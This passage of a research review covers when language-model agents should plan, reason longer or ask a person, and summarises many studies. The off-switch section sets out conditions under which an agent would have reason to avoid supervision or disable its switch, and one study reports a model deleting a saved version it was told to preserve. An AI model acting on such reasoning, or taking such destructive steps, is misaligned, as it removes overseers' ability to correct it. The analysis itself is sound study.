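Ning and colleagues also compared one review halfway through a task with continuous review from the same point. When the reviewer could replace the program, the agent completed 13 of 20 tasks with one review and 14 with continuous review, which took 294 reviews instead of 20. A difference of one task in 20 is too small to show that either schedule is better. The single reviews led to only one change across the 20 tasks, so most of those reviews could not have helped or harmed. The agent also completed 13 tasks with no review. A working agent couldn't follow the halfway schedule exactly, because Ning and colleagues found the halfway point from a completed run of the same program. Since the reviewer was a language model, the result doesn't show how often a person should review an agent's work.

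In another test on 20 newly written programs, Ning and colleagues protected each replacement from review until it had made five calls. This reduced the text the models generated by 19.4%, but the agent completed 13 tasks instead of 14. The agent with protected replacements failed the other task because it ran out of calls; it never switched to reading 300 files at once, as the continuously reviewed agent had. Protecting every replacement for the same number of calls gives good programs time to work but also delays the review of bad ones.

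## How often should a language-model agent plan?

A language-model agent can write a new plan before every action, every few steps, or never, or its designer can let the model decide when to plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, compared these options in games. Planning every few steps usually worked better than either extreme, but the models couldn't choose the timing well until they were trained to do so.

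### What an agent gains and loses by planning again

At each step, Paglieri and colleagues' agent can write a new plan and then act, or keep its old plan and only act. They call the benefit of a new plan the planning advantage:

A(c) = E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)]

Here c is the agent's context, p is its current plan, p′ is the plan it would write now, and V is the reward it can expect from then on. E averages over the plans it might write. This quantity resembles the value of computation before subtracting the penalty for computing, but it can be negative, because the agent adopts the new plan even if the old one was better.

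The benefit has to outweigh three costs. Writing a plan uses tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes and that users pay for. It also causes delay, which matters if the world changes in the meantime. And frequent changes of plan can make an agent's behaviour unstable, for example when it drops one subgoal for another and then goes back. Paglieri and colleagues describe the loss from instability as

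k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, with 1 as perfect, and k sets the size of the effect. An agent with perfect plans would lose nothing by replanning constantly. The formula is only conceptual, and they never calculated its value.

An old plan also becomes less useful as the agent acts and its surroundings change, which they call plan drift. A fixed loss for each new plan, combined with drift, is enough to make an intermediate frequency best. Suppose that revising its plan delays the database agent by 48 seconds, and that each step it has taken since the last revision adds an average of 6 seconds of wasted work to the next one. If it revises every k steps, it loses an average of

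48/k + 3(k − 1)

seconds per step. That is 48 seconds if it revises before every step, 21 if it revises every four steps, and 48 again if it revises every sixteen. Revising every two steps or every eight loses 27 seconds, so the agent only needs to get the frequency roughly right.

### Planning every few steps in two games

Paglieri and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters, working from text descriptions of its surroundings. The researchers also built a graph-search task, in which the agent moves between connected points to reach a target. It sees only the connections near it, so it often runs into dead ends.

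Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, attempted 100 random versions each of Crafter and the graph search without being trained for either. In some runs it never planned, and in others it planned every step, every two steps, every four and so on. In Crafter, it earned a reward of 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned every step. Success in the graph search also peaked at an intermediate frequency.

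Constant planning did worse than planning every four steps. It must have made the agent act worse, because the score didn't count tokens and both games waited for the agent's next move. In the graph search, the agent that planned every step was the most likely to return to the point it had left two moves earlier, which fits instability. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the longer record of plans may also have distracted the model, but their test doesn't separate this explanation from instability.

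The gain was modest for the amount of extra text. In Crafter, the agent that planned every four steps wrote about 11,500 tokens, roughly 20 times as many as the one that never planned. The best frequency also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the graph search when it planned only at the start or not at all than when it planned often. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the graph search was too easy to need planning. In Crafter, constant planning hurt Gemini partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning. We can learn little about planning from that formatting problem.

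Prompting didn't solve the problem of when to plan. When Paglieri and colleagues gave models instructions such as "plan only when necessary", the models often planned every time or never. Following such an instruction requires the model to predict whether a plan it hasn't written yet would be better than the one it has.

### Training a model to choose the moment

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8B model in two stages. The 70B model first produced 1,024 recorded stretches of Crafter play, planning at intervals that varied from 2 to 12 steps. In the first stage, one version of the 8B model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions in these recordings, and another learned to imitate only the actions. In the second stage, the models played Crafter themselves, and reinforcement learning made higher-reward behaviour more likely. The table shows the reward for each version,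 with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.286 (992) | 0.343 (1,870) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 (505) | 0.210 (10,819) |
| Both | 0.298 (878) | 0.387 (1,714) |

With both stages, the 8B agent that chose when to plan scored 0.387, slightly more than the 70B model's best score of 0.379, and used 85% fewer tokens. But the 8B model had trained on Crafter and the 70B model hadn't, so the result reflects that training as well as the choice of when to plan. A fairer comparison is with the 8B agent that never planned, which scored much lower, at 0.298.

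Some of that gap may come from the demonstrations. The version that learned from plans was already ahead before reinforcement learning, perhaps because a plan explains the next few actions, which makes them easier to imitate. Paglieri and colleagues didn't train an 8B agent to plan at fixed intervals, so their results don't show how much better it is for an agent to choose when to plan than to plan every four steps.

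When an agent was trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, planning hurt its performance. It wrote over 10,000 tokens and scored lower than an agent that never planned. A designer who only rewards success and expects good planning habits to appear may get a similar result, at least with a small model.

The timing was still far from perfect after both stages. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, classified 20% of the agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as replaced for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. The agent neither finished the remaining plans, about 39%, in that time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

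When Paglieri and colleagues deducted reward for each token of planning, the agents planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a well-practised agent no longer needs to write out some of its planning. Leaving it out saves tokens, but a supervisor can't read or correct a plan that the agent never writes.

### Steering an agent with a person's plan

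Paglieri and colleagues also replaced the agent's plans with human-written ones. One plan was to move east, fight a skeleton and then collect iron. Another was for the agent to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone for the night, which no agent had done on its own during training. With a series of human plans, the agent made an iron pickaxe and completed the game by mining a diamond, which none of the agents had managed alone.

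Only the agent with both stages of training followed human plans reliably. The original model and the model trained only to imitate demonstrations strayed from those plans more and made more mistakes in combat. Learning to follow its own plans seems to have taught the agent to follow human ones too. However, the evidence is a set of selected games with no success rate, and getting the diamond took about 20 attempts.

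The human plans also served the goal the agent had been trained to pursue. A supervisor may need an agent to accept a plan that slows it down or leaves its task unfinished, such as keeping the old database for another month. Following a plan that leads to a diamond is weak evidence that an agent would also follow a plan that hinders its task.

### Choosing between a quick reaction and a search

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) studied the same decision without language models, and counted the delay caused by planning, which Paglieri and colleagues' games left out. A controller chooses between a quick policy, which picks an action immediately, and a planner, which searches ahead to one of three depths. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning takes half a unit for each step the planner looks ahead. Planning and carrying out ten steps therefore takes 15 units, while ten quick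 reactions take 10.

The quick policy is a group of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The networks tend to give uncertain or conflicting answers in unfamiliar situations, so the controller uses their uncertainty as a sign that it should plan. The controller also receives the distance to the goal and its own last choice, along with a short history of all three inputs. It was trained with reinforcement learning to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

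The table gives the average time to reach the goal, including planning time. The last column gives the share of choices in which the controller picked the quick policy.

| World | Controller | Best fixed planning depth | Quick policy only | Quick choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push: push boxes to their places | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium) | 133.0 | 44.4% |
| DoorKey: find a key, then open a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium) | 135.2 | 23.8% |
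| Fetch: move a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 (long) | 132.4 | 77.0% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long) | 56.2 | 51.1% |
| Navigation in open space | 39.6 | 41.2 (short) | 140.8 | 20.0% |

The controller, which chose case by case, was fastest in all five worlds. Compared with the best fixed depth, it saved less than a tenth of the time in DoorKey and Navigation, but roughly half or more in Box Push and Fetch. The quick policy looks very bad alone because half of the tasks were unfamiliar to it. The last column understates how many actions came from plans, because a plan covers many actions and a quick choice covers only one.

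Box Push is the most relevant of these worlds to the database agent, because a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out. The controller used only quick reactions and long plans there, never short or medium plans. Labiosa and Hanna infer that it learned to avoid quick reactions where a mistake would end the task. Without the uncertainty score, its average time in Box Push rose from 24.3 to 73.9, and without the history it rose to 110.7. In DoorKey and Navigation, removing either made little difference.

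When planning took longer, the controller planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of planning depths. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how far ahead to plan. When they made the effects of actions less predictable, the controller cut back mainly on long plans, which fell from about 20% of its choices to 5%. Their agent carries out each plan to the end without observing its surroundings again, so errors build up over long plans.

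These results depend on a planner with a perfect model of its world, and the database agent has no such planner. If it reasons longer about an unfamiliar "notes" field, it may only become more confident in a wrong guess.

### Rewarding a model for reasoning only where it helps

Earlier work trained language models to reason selectively on single questions. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward:

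R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × length(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer and z the written reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last term subtracts a penalty γ for each token. Reasoning that raises the probability from 10% to 40% scores the same as reasoning of the same length that raises it from 20% to 80%.

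In one experiment, a model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question and was then trained on those that scored above average. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% on a rescaled measure of accuracy and wrote 146 tokens per question. The usual method, which keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, gave 61.9% with 215 tokens. The trained models also wrote much less on easy questions than on hard ones. But an agent's reasoning can affect its later actions, and a test with single questions can't measure that.

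Work in 2026 extended the idea to agents. *Ares* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to choose how much an agent should reason at each step. The agent used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than with constant high effort, with little loss of success. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) accounts for reasoning that stays useful over several turns. The database agent, for example, could work out the date format once and use it for all eight batches. The paper's method removes the reasoning from one turn of a recorded task and measures how much this lowers the model's probability of taking the right actions in that turn and later ones. If the probability barely drops, the agent learns to skip reasoning at that point.

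*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SR²AM, an agent with an explicit step for deciding whether to plan. At each turn, a part called the configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. If it chooses to plan, the planner writes down the current situation, the proposed actions and the situation it expects after each. The actor then does the detailed reasoning and takes the action. One language model produces the output of all three parts.

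To create training examples for the 30B version, Deng and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, solving problems with tools. Another model marked the turns that needed planning and rewrote the plans in the new form. SR²AM trained on 10,787 examples and then with reinforcement learning. On 11 sets of questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web search, it answered an average of 71.3% correctly. It used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than other strong agents of similar size. The best of those agents, MiroThinker, scored 74.2% with about twice as many tokens.

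Deciding when to plan seems to account for only a small part of this saving. Before reinforcement learning, SR²AM averaged 4,925 tokens, and removing its ability to skip planning raised this by 11%, to 5,451. A model that learned from DeepSeek's original reasoning, with no added plans, used only 3,844 tokens and was nearly as accurate (65.3%, against 66.6% for SR²AM). Structured reasoning may matter more during reinforcement learning. In a test with 8B models, SR²AM ended at 56.2% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model with unstructured reasoning, and used 34.1% fewer tokens. However, only SR²AM had learned from examples beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

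Deng and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning made SR²AM plan further ahead rather than more often. Its average planning horizon grew by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points. Before training, however, it already planned on most turns. After training, it skipped planning on 13.6% of turns and wrote plans of two or more steps on 14.9%. On the remaining turns, roughly 70%, its plan had a single step. A step in these plans can stand for several actions, but planning one step at a time is still closer to ReAct than to writing a 40-step plan for a database move.

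### Thinking too much or checking too little

Language models can also reason at length about what a tool would return instead of running it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in about 4,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. It defines overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning without getting feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent may keep planning without acting, run several dependent actions without waiting for the first result, or declare the task finished without testing its work. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10 without seeing whether it had succeeded.

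Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. This correlation could partly reflect failure causing overthinking, since an agent that is already failing may fall back on its own reasoning. Still, the score was useful for choosing between attempts. OpenAI's o1 model solved 29.1% of tasks at high reasoning effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800.

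A high overthinking score on this measure doesn't mean that an agent used many tokens. o1 averaged slightly higher at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43). An agent that reasons briefly may also be quicker to assume that its change worked, so telling the database agent to think less could make it skip the query that would have settled the matter.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of effort levels on eight much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, one version of GPT-5.6 solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort. At the next level up it solved 73, gaining five tasks and losing eight. These losses don't show that extra reasoning harmed the agent, because each agent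 made only one attempt per task at each level, and in a separate test with four attempts, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

The evidence on cost is stronger. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 solved at every level, the highest of these settings cost about 2.5 times as much as the lowest reasoning level. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. Without reasoning, a smaller GPT-5.6 model needed 21.5 calls on average, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much overall.

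The models couldn't reliably choose their own effort level from the task description. Sun and colleagues got better results with a simple rule that starts at the lowest level and switches to the highest only if a check shows that the attempt failed. The rule matched or beat always using the highest level for every model and benchmark. It requires a trustworthy check and a task the agent can retry. The database agent could use it for converting a batch, but not for the deletion.

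### Do written plans help software agents?

Software work is more like the database move than Crafter is, and several studies from 2026 tested written plans on it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software faults. The standard plan given to the models was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and check the change. All four models solved fewer tasks without it. The drop was small for the two models that already worked in roughly this way, and larger for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, even though they had often ignored parts of the plan.

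Agents often did worse with a plan that was missing a step than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out checking the change, because it submitted faulty work it would otherwise have corrected. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret, since altered plans also made it write tool commands in the wrong format, which ended many attempts early.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models, even though the agents did no new planning. It helped because the reminder brought them back to the task when they drifted. Frequent planning may help in other experiments for the same reason. For the database agent, repeating an approved plan would also be safer than writing a new one every few steps, because the person's approval would still apply.

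Which model writes the plan may matter more than how often the agent plans. In *DCAS* (2026), a 30B coding model solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a separate planning step and 48.2% when it wrote its own plan first. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the plan, the coding model's success rate was 15 percentage points higher than without a planning step.

These gains may not carry over to the latest models. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tests agents on long programming tasks, an instruction to plan before coding raised some of the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and lowered others. Newer models may do much of this planning without being told to. None of these software tests varied how often a current model writes a new plan. The peak at every four steps in Crafter came from an older model playing a game, so it would be a mistake to use that number for a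 database agent.

### Planning again when something unexpected happens

An agent can also wait for a reason to replan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned one tool call at a time with agents that planned every call in advance and replanned only if a call failed. The agents answered questions using databases and Wikipedia. The two approaches were about equally accurate, even on questions that needed long chains of calls, but planning in advance used a third to a half as many tokens. Otani and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found full plans brittle because the agents in those studies had no way to recover from a failure.

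In their database questions, a call counted as a failure if it returned no valid result. That definition would miss the error the database agent is most likely to make. If the agent swaps the day and month in a batch, every command runs normally and nothing triggers a new plan. Replanning only after a failure works only if the agent's checks also catch errors that don't stop a command from running.

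An agent can also replan when events contradict its expectations. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its beliefs. In one setting, it replanned twice per run on average, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned a similar reward. Exploration can also reveal such contradictions. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more of their subgoals when they explored a website and then revised their plan once, although the new plans were less similar to human-written plans.

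Constant replanning is sometimes best. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller that planned how to push a block into position succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, about 17 when it replanned every four steps, and 12.9 every six. Each time, it searched for the next pushes from the block's latest position, so replanning probably corrected small errors before they grew. The planner was not a language model writing a new strategy each time.

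Frequent replanning is less attractive when a language-model agent's environment changes while it plans. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how each new plan takes longer as the record of observations, failures and messages grows. It proposes a controller that decides whether to replan and limits the text and time for each attempt. An agent that replans late in a 40-step migration would also be slowed by its long record, and customers might change their details before it finishes planning.

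### What the experiments measured

The main experiments varied different things, so their results don't add up to one recommended frequency.

| Study | What varied | Tasks | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues | How often the agent writes a plan, and its training | Games | Reward, success and tokens |
| Labiosa and Hanna | Quick reaction or search, and depth of search | Simulated movement and puzzles | Time to the goal |
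| Deng and colleagues | Parts of the planning structure | Questions answered with tools | Accuracy and tokens |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning effort for a whole task | Questions and software | Success and expense |
| Liu and colleagues | Content, order and repetition of a given plan | Software faults | Success and adherence to the plan |
| Otani and colleagues | Planning one call or all calls ahead | Questions about data | Accuracy and tokens |

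None of these studies measured harm. An agent that leaves a fault unrepaired and one that deletes something the user needs are both counted as failing the task. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort than at lower effort, but it also rewrote a project's history and removed a saved version that it was supposed to preserve. The lower-effort attempt passed. Labiosa and Hanna included irreversible mistakes, but their results show a ruined puzzle only as lost time.

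## When should an agent ask a person instead of thinking longer or acting?

Suppose the database agent finds 3,000 customers marked "inactive" with no instructions about them. It can't work out by thinking whether the company wants to keep these records, but an employee could tell it in a minute. If the agent puts the chance that the company wants them at 70%, and a wrong choice either way takes 30 minutes to correct, copying them without asking wastes 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes on average. The agent should therefore spend a minute asking. If it were 98% sure, copying them without asking would waste only 0.6 minutes on average, which is less than the question would take, so it should go ahead.

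Whether an agent should ask a person depends on the value of the information that person could provide. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule for language-model agents. The agent asks only while the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the user's time and effort. The rule for when to stop thinking has the same form, but asking mostly takes someone else's time and effort, so an agent that counts only its own time will ask too often.

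### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), gave an early version of this rule for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped with scheduling. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, so the expected value of acting is

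p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted).

The other two options have the same kind of formula, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose that helping a user who wants help is worth 1, as is leaving alone a user who doesn't, and that either mistake is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases because it leads to the right result but interrupts the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting is worth p on average and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. The program should therefore do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%.

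These two thresholds depend on how harmful a mistake would be and how busy the user is. If an unwanted action is worth −3 instead of 0, the program should be 95% sure before it acts without asking. If the user is concentrating on something else and asking is worth only 0.6, the original range for asking shrinks to 40–60%. An agent that uses the same confidence threshold for every action will therefore ask too often about harmless steps or too rarely about dangerous ones.

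Horvitz also recommends that an agent do less when it is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. Similarly, the database agent could copy the inactive customers into a separate table, which keeps both options open until somebody has time to answer.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping, using language models to estimate the probabilities. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to identify animals and diagnose diseases by asking questions. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule would on average do at least as well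 as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

### Letting a person veto an action

An agent can also ask for permission when it already has an action in mind. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In their model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure of U.

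If the person judges perfectly, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0) in each case. Without the person, the robot has to make one choice for all cases, so it gets the better of the action's average value and 0. Waiting is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose deleting the old database is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Deleting it without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If a perfect judge decides first, the deletion goes ahead only when it is worth +10, for an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent should therefore ask as long as the loss from asking is less than 5, the difference between the two averages.

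The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If vetoes were random and stopped half of all deletions, waiting would be worth only 2. An agent that sees its supervisor's vetoes as random has a reason to avoid supervision, even if it wants what is best for the supervisor.

### When the person or the agent is wrong

People make mistakes, so the table shows what asking about the deletion is worth if the person is equally likely to misjudge a good deletion and a bad one. These values don't subtract the downsides of asking.

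| The person's judgment | Value of asking | Gain over deleting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Approves everything | 4 | 0 |

Asking a person who approves everything gains nothing and still takes up their time. If the person's error rate is above about 36%, asking makes the result worse even if it takes no time, because the person blocks too many good deletions.

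Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the gain from waiting when the agent's estimate of U follows a normal distribution:

gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the agent's average estimate of U, σ² measures its uncertainty, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The slope π′(U) is high if the person is much more likely to allow a slightly better action. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules what the agent considers best. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the agent is unsure and the person's decision closely follows the action's true worth. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

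In the paper's model of human error, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. This is optimistic for a database move, because a copy without the old customer numbers looks complete. An employee may approve deleting the original without realising how much depends on the decision.

The agent can also misjudge how certain it should be. If it believes the deletion is 99% likely to be good when the true figure is 90%, it will calculate that deleting at once is worth 9.4 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.5. If asking costs 1, it will delete without asking, even though the true gain is 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no doubt about U should wait only if it believes the person always judges correctly. But an agent made to doubt everything would give up useful actions or wait for permission too often. In their simulations, the agent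 produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Current agents don't reliably estimate their own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of four models during tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some overconfidence appeared only late in the tasks, and averaging over all steps hid it. The database agent deletes the original at the end of its task, so its own confidence would be a poor reason not to ask a person first.

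The off-switch game also covers only one decision, and in it the agent can learn about U only from the person's veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### Searching before asking

The answer about inactive customers may already be in a policy document, where the agent could find it without interrupting anyone. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model the choice between searching and asking. An agent needs a missing fact to finish its task. In each period, it can search for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to a person who is only sometimes available, then keep working or searching while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

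Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The numerator is the probability that the records contain the fact, the first k searches miss it, and the next search finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, whether or not the records contain the fact. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact.

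For an agent with no other work to do, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which the agent should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. If the question is already waiting and the person is unavailable, the agent should search again only if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time spent answering, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the probability that the person is available in a given period. A successful search avoids taking the person's time and waiting an average of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent stops searching after five failures.

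The threshold for asking also depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. With the same numbers, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. Once the agent has asked, the interruption has already happened, so the penalty no longer matters. An agent may therefore do best to ask at once and keep searching.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than one without, because the person can answer while the agent works, but the agent can't search and work at the same time. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the fact, and a single search will find it if they do. The agent should search first if it has no other work, but ask first if it has one period of other work. Asking first means the person has a 75% chance of having to answer, up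 from 50%.

Letting agents withdraw questions can have a similar effect. In the same example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person answers more often. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses the person's attention.

### Several agents and one person

Employees may supervise several agents at once, and answering one agent delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score always gives the best order for answering questions if it is based on each question's own urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer itself.

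In the counterexample, the person can answer one question per period. Task A is urgent, with a delay penalty of 4 per period, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B has a delay penalty of 1, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C has a delay penalty of 0.5, and only the person can answer its question. The table shows the expected total penalty for each choice of first question.

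| Waiting questions | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. When C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person is answering B, which leaves the person free to answer C next. If the person answered A first, B and C would probably both still need answers. A score calculated separately for each task would always rank A and B in the same order, so it must be wrong in one of these cases.

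Calculating the best policy for many tasks at once takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, which shows how much performance is lost when the two tasks in a pair share a person. The controller adds up these losses and uses the total to choose what every agent does next.

They tested this method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above in the worst case. Compared with three common rules, it saved:

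- 18.2% over always asking about the most urgent task first
- 28.7% over having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask
- 30.6% over always asking in random order

Most of this saving came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking on each task. A version that did this but ignored that the tasks shared one person had costs only about 1% higher on average. Accounting for the shared person mattered more in larger groups of tasks, saving 12.1% with 48 tasks.

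Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks under the different policies. The coordinated policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two others when the person was always available and search costs were high. When the person was rarely available and search costs were high, it cost 11.2% less than the version that ignored sharing. The theoretical model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%, but the measured savings varied widely across the ten cases in that setting.

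In the model, every answer is correct and an agent never acts on a guess. In the database move, guessing is the main danger, because the agent can copy or delete the inactive customers' records without knowing what the company wants.

### What agents fail to ask about

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents ask for missing information. They removed details from the instructions for long tasks involving software faults, office work and online tools, producing 285 incomplete versions. A simulated user could supply the missing details if the agent asked. On the online-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every task with full instructions. With incomplete instructions, it succeeded on 47% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 78% when it could.

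Asking more often didn't always help more. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points. Sonnet also adjusted to the user's situation, asking 266 questions across 300 attempts when its prompt described a user waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive. Asking a busy user less is roughly what Horvitz's rule recommends, but Sonnet also completed less of its work in that case.

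In a comparison of prompting methods, agents that wrote an explicit plan asked the most questions. Pu and colleagues suggest that planning exposes more uncertainties. While writing out the verification step, the database agent might realize that it doesn't know which records have to match.

Other gaps appear only after work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, most with three to five gaps that an agent had to resolve by asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On the software tasks, its success fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Missing one gap was enough to fail a task, and an agent that independently notices each of four gaps with probability 0.61 notices all four only 14% of the time.

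On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asked all its questions before exploring would therefore miss most of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues found that some models formed confident wrong beliefs and never noticed a gap. When they trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks.

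An agent also has to recognise when it doesn't need to ask. Testing it only on vague instructions doesn't measure this, because an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear instructions. Other methods that asked at similar rates varied widely in how often they judged correctly.

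Missing restrictions are the most worrying gaps in an agent's instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 20,160 times on 48 tasks with complete, ambiguous or missing information. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the restrictions fell by 73 points.

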